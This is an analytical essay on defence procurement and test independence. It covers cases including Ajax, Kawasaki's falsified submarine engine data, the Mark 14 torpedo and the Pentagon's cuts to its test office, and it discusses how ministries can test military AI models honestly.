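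On the day of the review, the ministry also added £2.2 billion to the budget, bringing the total to about £8.5 billion (Lynch, 2026, *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*). The minister told Parliament that the money mainly pays for maintenance and operating support that the ministry had always planned. Several headlines presented the £2.2 billion as the price of repairs, which greatly overstates what the faults have cost. A smaller part of the money pays for improvements, which still have to pass trials. *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (Fox and Lion, 2026) lists these as an automatic track tensioner, better crew comfort and better protection. An opposition spokesman replied that the government's investment plan had not accounted for the money.

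### Did anyone accept Ajax to protect jobs?

In their published findings, neither review attributes the failures to pressure to protect the factory. Sheldon's terms of reference ruled out judging the contractor or the original decision to buy, so that review could hardly have done so. The pressure Sheldon documents came mostly from the schedule. Managers called the 2020 date "immovable", and one compared it to the opening of the Olympics. The regiment that was to receive the first vehicles had already moved barracks. Yet the planners had chosen a date that they had only an even chance of meeting by their own method. Sheldon concluded that attachment to the date led to compromises on safety and influenced decisions to continue trials despite warnings.

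The army also had its reputation to think about, because the government was reassessing all defence and foreign policy in 2020 and the services were competing for money. Officials worried about what MPs might say if Ajax looked weak, which encouraged optimistic reports. Cancellation was never a serious possibility. Most of the money was already committed, and the ministry's top civil servant at the time told the review that he knew of no alternative and that the vehicle Ajax would replace was "distinctly antiquated".

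The army would have felt much the same pressure if the vehicle had been imported rather than built in Wales, because it had promised a regiment the vehicle by July 2020 and had nothing else on order.

Some of the evidence suggests that home production contributed to the trouble. Sheldon lists the decision to move production to Britain, to a site that had never made armoured vehicles, as one of the causes. The contract also rewarded manufacture more than proof that the design worked. During 2020 the procurement agency paid General Dynamics 40 to 45 per cent of the sums at issue each quarter, although officials had concluded that the contract entitled them to withhold payment. The agency's leaders said that withholding it would have caused worse delays, and that in the pandemic they had to support a "Critical Supplier" and the firms that supplied it. That last reason is at least partly industrial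 policy. The government also hoped to export the vehicle, as Bro Radio reported in November 2025, and further injuries would have damaged those hopes.

Fox and Lion report that Simcock's explanation was optimism bias, poor communication and a failure to listen inside the ministry, and that he found no evidence that leaders knowingly hid safety concerns from ministers. The most worrying finding is that the 2023 review had already identified many of the shortcomings, which persisted even though all the leaders had changed. That review had recommended that reports to ministers include dissenting opinions from within the programme, but two years later a minister who made a special effort to ask about safety still got the wrong answer.

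*Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, gives an explanation that supporters of home production can use. For more than 15 years the army and the ministry failed to follow through on one armoured vehicle project after another, and both industry and government lost people who understood the subject. A government without its own experts has to believe what companies tell it. RUSI concludes that a state that wants a national industry has to keep placing orders. That may be true, but government experts would have been just as useful for checking an import.

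### Tejas, and the case for waivers

India's Tejas, a light fighter designed at home, is a more open example of accepting an unfinished system. The air force gave it a first, limited clearance in December 2013. In 2015, India's state auditor reported that the aircraft fell short of requirements in 53 respects, which reduced its combat capability and its chances of survival. The air force had granted permanent waivers for 20 of the shortfalls and temporary concessions for the other 33, which the developers still had to fix. The aircraft received its final clearance only in February 2019.

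India's Tejas programme recorded 53 exceptions, leaving a list that an auditor could count and Parliament could ask about. Britain's Ajax programme instead rewrote its definition of readiness, so a count of formal waivers would have made Ajax look better than Tejas.

There is a good case for waivers, partly because early users find faults that testers didn't think to look for. A squadron that flies a few early aircraft every day will discover the panel that mechanics can't reach and the warning light that comes on for no reason, and the engineers can correct these before they build the rest. Forbidding any use until the system meets every requirement would delay these discoveries. Some requirements may also be wrong, and an army that sets 1,200 of them has almost certainly included some it doesn't need.

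Waiting for a new system is also dangerous, because the forces must keep using older equipment. While India waited for the Tejas, its air force kept flying old MiG-21s and paid to upgrade other ageing aircraft. Officials should compare the risks of using the new system with its known faults to the risks of whatever the forces will use until those faults are fixed. Those who argue against waiting should therefore be able to say how dangerous the old equipment is, but in the Ajax case they mostly said that it was old.

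These arguments support using a few examples early. Users will discover most of what they can with the first dozen vehicles, and the two-hundredth adds little except another vehicle to modify. The arguments do not justify using a system outside the limits that the tests support, or telling a minister that it is safe when the evidence is mixed. A defensible waiver states which requirement the system failed, how many examples the forces may take, and when the permission runs out. It also goes to somebody senior enough to refuse it, which the lieutenant colonel in charge of the Ajax trials was not.

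### Do imports get stricter treatment?

If governments are lenient with home industry, we would expect them to be harder on foreign suppliers, and there is some evidence that they are. The NH90 helicopter is a European design that several countries build and others import. Norway ended its contract in 2022, after years of late deliveries and poor availability, and asked for a refund. Australia, which calls the aircraft the MRH90, retired its fleet early, in 2023. France, Germany and Italy, whose companies build it, have kept theirs.

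The helicopter is nearly the same in every country, so this is about as close as procurement comes to a controlled comparison, but the countries' circumstances differed. Norway and Australia had small fleets a long way from the main factories, which made spare parts harder to get, and both could buy American helicopters already in production. Norway had also ordered its aircraft in 2001, so its response came after two decades and is weak evidence of strictness. Australia retired its helicopters even though it had assembled most of them in Brisbane.

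Governments do not always favour home-built systems. Supporters of India's home-built Arjun tank have complained for years that the army held it to tougher standards than the Russian T-90, which it preferred. Britain cancelled its home-built Nimrod aircraft despite the jobs at stake.

In 1986 the defence secretary could buy Boeing's aircraft instead of Nimrod, whereas in 2020 the ministry had no replacement for Ajax ready. That difference probably matters more than the origin of either system, because a minister can more easily believe a bad test result when there is something else to buy. A home-production policy can indirectly reduce the alternatives, since a government committed to a national product seldom pays to keep a foreign one available and may drive away bidders who think they cannot win.

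The available cases are not enough to establish how often ministries make concessions to domestic suppliers. Ministries publish these concessions less readily than their disputes with foreign suppliers, and they have no reason to publish the many small waivers that cause no trouble.

### Two German strike drones

At least one country has ordered a military AI system after it performed poorly in trials. Two young German firms, Helsing and Stark, make drones that explode on their targets and use software to help them navigate and find those targets. In the autumn of 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Stark's drone, the Virtus, had missed in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied, in essence, that failing often is how it develops its products. Early in 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders from both companies.

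Four attempts are a very small test, even when all four miss. If a drone hits its target with probability *h* and the attempts are independent, the chance of four misses in a row is (1 − *h*)⁴. For a drone that hits half the time, that is about 6 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the four misses rule out only a hit rate above about 53 per cent. They justify more tests, but they don't support a claim that the drone works. They are also weak evidence about the AI by itself, because a drone can miss through a fault in its motor, radio link or battery.

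Whether Germany made a mistake depends on the terms of its order. If the army has committed to only a few drones, with the rest to follow only after further trials, the order is the sort of early use that the case for waivers supports. If the army has to take the full number regardless of the trial results, the order repeats the Ajax arrangement, in which production began before the design was proven. Germany did at least order from two competing firms, so it can turn to the other if one firm's drones keep missing their targets.

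### What three months leave time for

Britain wants to buy this kind of technology much faster. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set a target of three months to reach a contract for commercial technology that the forces can use quickly, compared with two years for major platforms. The push for speed is reasonable because drone designs in Ukraine change within weeks, and a drone that takes six years to buy will be obsolete when it arrives, however thoroughly it has been tested.

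Three months contain about 65 working days. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in a hundred, the ministry needs about 300 flights in a row without a failure. At five flights a day that takes 60 days, which leaves about five days for delivery, contracting and bad weather. If one flight fails, the ministry needs about 470 flights in total, which would take 94 days and miss the three-month target.

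However, the three months cover only the time to sign a contract, not to accept the system. The ministry can sign quickly for a small batch, test it, and make later payments depend on the results. This safeguard weakens if people treat the signature as the decision and the later trials as a formality. By the time of the trials, the contract has been announced, and a young company may need the next payment to survive. Officials who have just supported a promising national firm will find it about as hard to withhold money from it as they did from General Dynamics.

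For software alone, three months is plenty if the ministry already has good test images and knows what result it will accept. If it has to collect and label the images after the competition opens, the firms will have to wait for the test, and everyone will be tempted to use the developer's own images.

### When a model fails

A ministry can replace a failed model more easily than a failed vehicle. It can test a rival model on the same cases the same day, and if its system accepts models from several suppliers, as Britain's Sovereign Harness should, it can switch to the rival without the nine-year wait that another airframe can involve. The ministry ought therefore to be under less pressure to accept a failed system, unless the government insists on a home-trained model. In most countries that would leave at most one possible supplier, and the ministry would again have no alternative, as with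 Ajax.

Jobs should also matter less, because an AI developer doesn't usually employ most of a town and its engineers can find other work. Prestige and public investment may matter instead. If the armed forces reject a model from a company that Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has backed, the same government has to explain both the rejection and the investment.

Models differ most clearly from vehicles when they are retested. A heater that keeps ice off the Surion's intakes in one cloud will keep it off in similar clouds, because the physics is the same. But if a model misidentifies 30 vehicles in 1,000 test images and the developer fine-tunes it on those 30, it may then get all 1,000 right and still make 28 mistakes on 1,000 new images, because it has learned little beyond those particular pictures. The fine-tuning may also have worsened something that worked before. A fair retest therefore needs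 images the developer has never seen, as well as the old tests of everything the model could already do. If a ministry gives the developer the failed images, as it naturally would with a cracked axle, it can no longer use them to check whether the fix works on new images.

Limits on use are likely to be the most common form of waiver for AI. The obvious one is a rule that a person must check every target the model proposes. But a person who has seen the model get 200 targets right, and has ten seconds for the next, may not check it carefully. The trial has to put a person in those conditions with some wrong targets mixed in, and the ministry has to count how many of the wrong ones the person approves.

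## Who produces the test results and who checks them

A count of the wrong targets an operator approves helps a ministry only if whoever counts them reports the true number. The maker can test the system and send the ministry the results, the ministry's staff can test it themselves, or a body that answers to neither the maker nor the officials in charge of the purchase can run the tests or at least check them.

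| Who tests | Who gains from a pass | What can stop a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The firm, which delivers and gets paid on time | Spot checks by the buyer, a whistleblower, fear of a penalty |
| The buyer | Officials and officers who have promised the system by a certain date | Complaints from users, auditors, a minister willing to cancel |
| An independent body | In principle, nobody who works there | Its access to the data and its right to publish, while its budget lasts |

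Most programmes combine these arrangements. An army may run its own long trials of a new engine design and then rely on the factory to test each engine it builds. Japan's best-known cases of falsified results come from such factory tests.

### Kawasaki's engine trials

Kawasaki Heavy Industries makes the diesel engines for Japan's submarines. Before delivering an engine, the company runs it on land and measures how much fuel it burns. From 1988 to 2021, its staff wrote the target values on the result sheets in place of the measured ones to deliver the engines on time. Baird Maritime's *Kawasaki barred from bidding in Japanese Defence Ministry tenders* reports false results for 66 engines. According to Jiji Press' *Defense Ministry Suspends Kawasaki Heavy from Bidding* (2025), the false data affect all 24 submarines in service except the newest.

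The ministry announced the result of its investigation in a one-page notice, *川崎重工業株式会社に対する指名停止措置について* (2025). Many of the engines burned more fuel than the specification allowed, but the ministry said this had not affected the submarines' safety or performance. That may well be true, since designers usually leave some margin. But the notice does not state how much extra fuel the engines burned, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and the ministry would have been reluctant to announce that it had 23 substandard submarines.

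The discovery began at another engine maker, IHI Power Systems. In February 2024 a whistleblower revealed that the company had been altering fuel data for decades, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Suspends Kawasaki Heavy Industries for Submarine Engine Data Fraud* (2025). That August, Kawasaki admitted falsifying data on its commercial engines. A committee of outside lawyers investigating those engines came across the submarine engines in June 2025. Kawasaki Heavy Industries (2025) says it told the ministry promptly in August, after the committee found that misconduct was very likely. The practice had lasted 33 years and had ended about four years earlier.

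Japanese manufacturers also falsified test data for commercial engines, which is evidence against blaming the fraud on a cosy relationship between the defence ministry and its national supplier. Kawasaki falsified data on 673 commercial engines, according to iMarine's *Japan’s Defense Ministry Penalizes Kawasaki Heavy Industries After Submarine/Marine Engine Test Fraud*. Hitachi Zosen, another Japanese manufacturer, investigated 1,366 engines, mostly for ships under foreign flags, and found unfalsified data for only two. Foreign shipowners had no reason to protect Japanese industry, but like the defence ministry, they had let the manufacturer run the tests and record the results.

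A few checks would probably have exposed the problem. Suppose that half of the 66 submarine engines burned too much fuel, and the ministry had picked five at random over the 33 years and measured their fuel consumption itself. The chance of all five meeting the specification would have been about 3 per cent. The inspectors would have needed their own instruments, because in the commercial trials Kawasaki had also modified the test equipment.

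They would also have needed to be independent of the company. In a separate affair, Kawasaki used fictitious transactions with subcontractors on submarine repairs to build up a slush fund of about 1.7 billion yen over six years, according to Marine Insight's *Japan Bans Kawasaki Heavy From Defense Bids After Decades-Long Submarine Data Fraud*. Some of the money bought game consoles, golf bags and watches for sailors. The gifts were worth only about 1.16 million yen in total, but three of the 11 recipients were supervisors who oversaw contracts with shipbuilders. A tax audit started the investigation into that scheme, as The Maritime Executive (2025) reported in July, and the ministry disciplined 93 of its members, including the vice minister. Nobody has shown that gifts influenced the engine tests, but in both affairs the misconduct was found by outsiders who neither delivered nor received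 the submarines.

### A ban of two and a half months

The ministry barred Kawasaki from bidding from 26 December 2025 to 11 March 2026. It had set the ban at five months and halved it because the company had reported the falsification and cooperated.

This was within the normal range. The ministry's rules for suspending contractors, *装備品等及び役務の調達に係る指名停止等の要領について（通達）* (2013), as amended to 2016, list 16 kinds of offence. Overcharging is listed separately and usually brings a ban of three to nine months. Falsified test results are not listed and would most naturally count as dishonest conduct, which brings one to nine months. Officials can halve the minimum when there are mitigating circumstances. They can also contract with a banned firm if they have an unavoidable reason and prior approval, or in an emergency when no other company can do the work, so a ban is weakest against the suppliers that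 are hardest to replace.

Nine years earlier, a fraud over much simpler equipment led to a slightly longer ban. Japan's Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency announced in *日本バルカー工業（株）ほかに対する指名停止措置について* (2016) that two subcontractors had reported false test results for hoses that ships use to refuel at sea. The agency imposed a three-month ban on both subcontractors and the firm that had delivered the hoses.

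In July 2026 Kawasaki also had to return about 270 million yen and pay 90 million in late charges, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *契約相手方からの返還金等の納入について* (2026). Two other shipbuilders that had not done some of their repair work each paid a penalty at least as large as the sum they returned. The notice lists no such penalty for Kawasaki's engines. The ministry's orders with Kawasaki were worth 638.3 billion yen in fiscal 2024, so the whole payment equalled about five hours' worth of orders. Nishanth P, in *Japan's Mitsubishi, Kawasaki report defence-led gains for 2025*, reported major financial gains at Kawasaki for the fiscal year that included the ban.

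Kawasaki's ban may have been short because the company admitted its misconduct. Reducing the penalty in such cases is sensible, because a firm that expects the full penalty will keep quiet. But Japan also depended on Kawasaki, whose engines were in every submarine, and a ban of several years would have hurt the navy at least as much as the company. Since 1970 Japan has followed a policy of replacing imported equipment with licence production and domestic designs. The Institute of Geoeconomics (2024) connects this policy with small orders for many kinds of equipment and an oligopoly whose members keep to their own niches.

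How well a penalty deters fraud depends on how likely the firm is to be caught. If a false pass gains a firm *G*, the chance of getting caught is *p* and being caught costs the firm *S*, then cheating doesn't pay when *p* × *S* is greater than *G*. If *G* is 10 million yen, the penalty must exceed 500 million yen when the firm has one chance in 50 of getting caught, but only 20 million when it has one chance in two. A ministry with several suppliers can make *S* large by taking its business elsewhere, while a ministry with one supplier has to raise *p* by checking more of the results itself.

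Sumitomo Heavy Industries falsified test data on at least 5,350 machine guns, a fraud that came to light in 2013. Some were foreign designs, made under licence, that other armies had used for years. Those armies' experience was good evidence about the designs but weak evidence about guns from a different factory, so each gun needed its own test. The ministry later let Sumitomo bid again, for a new machine gun in fiscal 2019. According to The Japan Times (2021), the company withdrew in March 2021 because the army wanted too few guns.

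### The Mark 14 torpedo

A government might hope to avoid such frauds by making the weapon itself, since a state arsenal has no shareholders. The US Navy itself made the Mark 14, its main submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested it under the navy's Bureau of Ordnance.

The torpedoes were expensive, so the station recovered and reused them after trials instead of blowing them up. For these trials it filled the nose with water, which made the nose lighter than a real warhead. The instrument that recorded the torpedo's depth also had much the same error as the torpedo's own depth control, so the two agreed even though both were wrong.

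Once the war began, submarine captains reported torpedoes that passed under their targets, and the bureau tended to blame the captains. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded American submarines in Western Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net. The holes showed that the torpedoes ran about 11 feet deeper than their setting. The bureau criticised the method, repeated the tests and accepted the finding that August. Correcting the depth revealed that the magnetic exploder was unreliable. After commanders switched it off, crews found that the ordinary firing pin often jammed when a torpedo hit a ship squarely. The navy did not fix the last of these faults until the autumn of 1943.

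Nobody at Newport seems to have falsified anything. The station had a reputation to defend and too little money for live shots, and no other organisation could contradict it until submariners did so in wartime. AI testing can have the same problem as the faulty depth recorder. Testers often use one language model to mark another's answers, because people are slow and expensive. If both models learned from the same data, the marker may share the other model's mistakes and fail to detect them.

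### Why Congress created an independent test office

The United States buys most of its weapons from its own industry, and by the early 1980s Congress had lost patience with how the Pentagon tested them. Legislators had in mind the M16 rifle, which had jammed in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that did badly in trials. In 1983 they created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The Senate voted for it by 91 to 5, according to a letter to the defence secretary from Senator Warren and other members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress without going through the officials who buy weapons.

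The military services still run the operational tests. For major programmes, the office approves the test plans, observes the trials, and reports whether they were adequate and whether the weapon works. The law generally prevents a major weapon from entering full production until the office has reported. The office cannot cancel a programme, and a defence secretary can buy a weapon despite a damning report, but the office can make sure that Congress hears about it. The defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985, after further operational tests.

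Even people who had run the Pentagon's purchasing valued its test office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes two of them, Frank Kendall and William LaPlante. Kendall said Congress saw the office as an honest broker because its reports gave a different account of programmes from the one the services gave.

### The cuts of 2025

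On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's testing office to eliminate redundant functions and anything the law did not require. His memo left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The office previously had 126 civilian posts. Hegseth promised in the memo that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication was likely, since the army, navy and air force have their own testers, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes.

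GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) nonetheless concluded that the office had lost capacity to oversee tests. The number of programmes on its list fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons, but its staff was cut much faster, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. Staff told GAO they were covering more programmes than before, or weapons they did not know well. The office had also lost its senior civilian deputies, whose rank had helped it deal with generals and admirals on more equal terms.

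The test office also lost its outside analysts. CBS News obtained a letter in which the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, told employees that the Pentagon had ended all their work for the office. Because the institute also managed the office's test data, the office's remaining staff had trouble accessing it for about two months.

Much of GAO's evidence comes from interviews with the remaining staff, who naturally think the office needs more people. GAO has not identified a faulty weapon that the office missed because of the cuts. But it warns that weapons could arrive with undocumented shortfalls, which nobody can count in advance.

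The office's position had not recovered by late summer 2026. In June it was still analysing its workload in response to questions from Congress. In early July only holders of a military access card could access DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026). By 31 July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and Senator Warren and her colleagues asked Hegseth to restore them. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that members of Congress were still demanding answers at the end of August. The law requires an unclassified version of the annual reports for Congress. In its defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress had also told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

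American firms built most of the Pentagon's major weapons in 1982, 2024 and 2026, yet over that period Congress made the checking of weapons much more independent and the defence secretary then made it much weaker. A country can evidently insist on building at home and still test strictly, if it pays people to do the testing and lets them report bad news. A smaller state would find this harder, because the United States has more money and more competing suppliers than most countries.

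The loss of the reports also affects countries that import American weapons. A foreign ministry considering the F-35 could once read an official American tester's criticisms of it free of charge. An importer that relied on those reports depended on the seller's government for assurance and had no say when that government withdrew them.

Oversight of fast purchases is particularly weak. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a route for quick prototypes and early fielding. In February 2026, only 15 of its roughly 110 efforts were on the test office's list. Staff told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid certain operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee such programmes. Military AI will often arrive by fast routes like this one, and the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release. An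 official overseeing six programmes will struggle to examine a new model closely every month.

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework could keep each command from inventing its own tests, but the Pentagon will need testers to apply it.

### Who tests military AI in Britain and Germany

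Buyers of AI can repeat the maker's tests more easily than buyers of submarine engines can. Japan's ministry would have struggled to put an installed engine back on the factory's test bed. A ministry that has a copy of a model and the images the developer tested it on can repeat every reported test in a few days, and would soon catch a developer that had typed in its target values as results. The developer could still mislead the buyer in subtler ways, by training the model on the test images, reporting only the tests that went well, or submitting one version for evaluation and delivering another. To prevent this, the buyer has to test the version it will use, on its own test cases that it has kept hidden from the developer.

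Britain has started to build such a service. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, describes a platform on which the Defence AI Centre can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The centre developed the platform with the British testing company Advai and a government investment fund, and aimed to have it running by March 2026. It builds on earlier work in which the Royal Navy compared models from several suppliers.

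The Arena is meant to sort candidates before more thorough testing, but the announcement also promises that it will eventually provide "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" much faster. That may come true for some narrow tasks, but an automatic comparison on a computer cannot replace an operational test of a system that tired operators will use under enemy attack. A ministry in a hurry may still be inclined to believe that it can.

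Testing many models at once also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose that 100 models each identify 90 per cent of vehicles correctly in the long run, and that the Arena tests each on 400 images. If the errors are random, the models' scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores will typically be about two and a half standard deviations above the average, or nearly 94 per cent. The ministry would then pick a model that appears to get just over 6 per cent of vehicles wrong but really gets 10 per cent wrong. It can correct for this by testing the winner again on new images and relying on the second score.

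The Arena will also give suppliers feedback so that they can improve their models. This helps small firms, but it uses up test cases, just as returning failed images to a developer does, so the centre will have to keep replacing those cases.

Some of the Arena's requirements come from JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024. The directive covers the whole life of a system and makes senior officers in each part of the defence organisation answerable for its responsible use. This puts a named person in charge, which the Ajax programme badly needed, but that person works for the organisation that wants the system. The Defence AI Centre is in a similar position, because it belongs to the group that handles the ministry's purchases and has orders to deliver equipment faster. Checks by either one count as testing by the buyer in the table above.

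Britain's AI Security Institute is further from the buyer. The government founded it in 2023, with an initial £100 million, to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers to cooperate. It mainly studies what a general model could help somebody do, such as carry out a cyberattack. A model can pass such a test and still mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. The institute has the right skills for military evaluation, but it would need military test cases, security-cleared staff and an explicit instruction to do the work.

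Germany's military is evaluating 30 AI tools that speed up battlefield decisions, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Most come from German companies. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the military's cyber command, expects a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full introduction in 2028. With 30 candidates, Germany should have an alternative if one fails.

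In April, Daum ruled out, for now, buying Maven, the Palantir tool that NATO commands and several allies use. There are good reasons not to depend on Palantir. But if Germany also leaves Maven out of the tests, it will learn which of the 30 tools is best but not how that tool compares with Maven. The ministry can test Maven without intending to buy it, if Palantir agrees.

### Testing a model the state has paid for

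A government that has invested in a national developer has more to lose from a bad test result. In Britain, the same department runs the Sovereign AI Unit and houses the AI Security Institute. If the institute tests a company that the unit has backed, one minister will receive both the test report and the questions about the investment. The ministry expects the Model Arena to find the best model, but also to help small British firms and strengthen a "sovereign AI ecosystem".

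In a small country, the experts who test a home-built model may be too close to the company that made it. If one company trains all of the country's large models, most people who understand such models will have worked there, studied with someone who works there, or hope to get a job there. Even an honest tester who knows the engineers may accept an explanation that would not satisfy a stranger. Testers of a foreign model are less likely to have such ties.

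A government can be strict with its own industry. Britain cancelled the Nimrod radar aircraft, and the Pentagon's test office criticised American weapons for four decades. In both cases, somebody had the technical knowledge to say that a system did not work and access to a minister or legislature. Testers of AI need the same knowledge and access, along with a budget that the people promoting the national developer cannot cut.

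AI models can also be tested blind, which is hardly possible with vehicles. A crew knows whether it is sitting in a British or a German tank, but an evaluator who sees only a model's answers need not know who trained it. The ministry could remove the names, add one or two foreign models for comparison, and set the pass mark before anyone sees a score. Blind testing works best for narrow tasks such as finding vehicles in photographs. Language models are harder to disguise because their styles are recognisable and their answers sometimes name the developer. The ministry could still overrule the result, but it would know the result when it did so.

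Allies could also test each other's models. A Norwegian evaluator has no stake in a French developer's share price and doesn't need votes from people who live near its offices. But allies compete for exports, so a bad report could look like an attempt to help a rival. Sharing the work among several countries would reduce that suspicion.

Test results are harder to publish for AI than for engines. An enemy gains very little from learning that an engine burns 3 per cent too much fuel, but one that learns a model misses vehicles under a certain pattern of netting can use that netting to hide its own. This is a good reason to keep details of AI tests secret, but officials can easily use it to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. Legislators could see the details in private while the public learns which systems the testers examined, how many failed and whether the ministry bought them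 anyway.

### Is assurance the missing part of sovereignty?

techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest post on the site of a technology trade association, argues that governments are putting their money in the wrong place. Owning the data centres and hosting the models, on this view, does not give a country control over systems whose failures it cannot describe. A buyer that can't test a model under realistic and hostile conditions has to believe the vendor, and the vendor's nationality does not change that. The post counts more than 400 AI initiatives in Britain's defence ministry. It credits the Defence AI Centre, the AI Security Institute and the government's defence laboratory with real expertise, but calls their efforts fragmented and too small for the amount of AI that the ministry is buying. It wants the government to fund evaluation as critical national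 infrastructure.

The post's main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. The company said that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the government disagreed, and according to the post neither side had an independent way to settle it. The example only partly supports the post's argument, because better tests could have shown how often a model fails at a given task, but not what failure rate is acceptable in a weapon or whether a supplier may forbid a use that its customer considers lawful. The US military also faced losing a system that it had no adequate substitute for, and better tests would not have provided one.

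The wider argument for testing is stronger than its example. Japan had its own domestically built submarine engines but did not know how much fuel they burned, because it left the measurements to the factory. With its own inspectors and a fuel meter, it would have known, wherever the engines were made. A good evaluation team also stays useful for longer than any one model, because it can test successive domestic and foreign models, along with their updates, and give a minister grounds for choosing between them. The argument is not wrong just because trade associations represent firms that would earn money from more testing.

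One good reply from supporters of local production is that expertise comes from practice. People who have trained a large model know where such models tend to fail, and a country that trains none may have trouble finding good testers. Britain's experience suggests this problem is manageable, since its institute tests leading American models even though Britain has no state-backed rival to them. It helps that London has many AI researchers, several of whom work for American companies.

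The other reply is that evaluators need access to a model, and a foreign government can take that access away, as the White House did for a time to British officials. A domestically trained model protects against this only if its developer has to give the state's testers access. Developers based in the country are not automatically obliged to do so, so a ministry has to write the requirement into the contract while it still has other bidders.

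## What the buyer is allowed to inspect

Britain once left a requirement of this kind out of a helicopter contract with an American firm, and eight new aircraft spent years in storage as a result. The case is one of the best arguments for building at home, because a ministry can usually get technical details more easily from a firm that answers only to its own country's laws than from one that also answers to a foreign government.

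### Eight Chinooks in storage

In 1995 the Ministry of Defence ordered 14 Chinook transport helicopters from Boeing. Six were a standard model, and they flew without trouble. The other eight, known as the Mk3, were for special forces and were meant to have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. They cost £259 million.

According to the National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), the trouble began when it emerged during the work that the displays for the weather radar and other new systems would not fit in the cockpit. The fully digital cockpit in the Dutch air force's Chinooks would have solved the problem, but the ministry could not afford it within the budget. It settled for a mixture of the existing dials and new digital displays that no other Chinook had.

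The mixed cockpit depended on software. British standards require specialists to analyse the documentation and *source code* (the instructions as programmers write them) of such software to show that it is sound. The contract did not require this analysis. Officials had expected to rely on the displays' similarity to the Dutch ones they were based on, but that argument failed because the combination was new.

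Boeing delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met the contract, but the contract covered only 55 of the 100 features that the ministry had classed as essential. Nobody could show that the flight instruments met British standards, so the ministry let the Mk3s fly only above 500 feet and clear of cloud, with pilots steering by what they could see outside. Under those limits, the helicopters were useful only for a few flight trials.

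One of the main electronics suppliers later offered access to some of the software data. The auditors warned that this might not help, because the analysis would be slow and expensive, and the older parts of the software did not suit the methods engineers use to confirm that a design is robust.

In 2004 the ministry chose a project called Fix to Field to make the Mk3s airworthy and suitable for special operations, then spent years negotiating the work and the price. By then commanders in Afghanistan were short of helicopters, and in March 2007 the ministry abandoned the project and decided to convert the aircraft to roughly the standard of its older Chinooks. It did not ask Boeing beforehand what the conversion would cost, and the estimate later rose by 70 per cent, according to the UK Parliament's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). The eight aircraft cost at least £422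 million in total, or more than £52 million each. The first converted helicopter made a successful test flight in July 2009, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Military equipment (post-conflict)*.

The conversion gave the aircraft a configuration close to one that Britain already flew, which avoided the need for the missing evidence. Edward Leigh, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, called the decision to buy without securing the source code "appalling". But the same foreign company supplied the six standard helicopters in the order, and Britain cleared those to fly. The Mk3s were different because Britain had asked for a unique cockpit and had not bought the means of checking it.

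### Euro Hawk

Germany had a similar problem with Euro Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone that combined German sensors with an American airframe, the Global Hawk. In 2007 the defence ministry signed a €430 million contract with a joint venture set up for the purpose by the American firm Northrop Grumman and the European group EADS. According to DW's *Chronicle* (2013), German military inspectors complained in 2009 that the manufacturer had provided no approved construction documents, which would have helped them issue a flight permit. Under pressure from the ministry, an inspector eventually carried out the tests for a temporary permit. The drone flew to Germany in July 2011, but could take off and land only in restricted airspace.

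At the end of that year the ministry discovered that full permits would cost another €500 to €600 million. Construction documents were missing for about 120 components. The minister, Thomas de Maizière, cancelled the programme in May 2013. The government had by then spent €668 million on it, according to the federal auditors' report covered in DW's *Auditor slams Euro Hawk project* (2013).

The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that Northrop Grumman was unwilling to hand over certain technical documents for certification. The contract also let the company refuse to disclose information to third parties. OSW (2013), a Polish research institute, reported that Germany's defence ministry restricted what federal auditors could see because of that clause, and noted that this restriction was contrary to German law.

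The two manufacturers disagreed, saying that the system had performed flawlessly and safely throughout its test flights and that reports of excessive certification costs were wrong. Part of the dispute was over the drone's lack of equipment to prevent collisions. Northrop Grumman said that Germany had asked for the drone without it, and that adding it would be as easy as putting a CD changer in a car already wired for one. Michael Brzoska, a peace researcher at the University of Hamburg, told DW in *Euro Hawk debacle* (2013) that fitting it would require data about the drone's control system, which the United States regards as secret.

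### Unsafe, or not shown to be safe?

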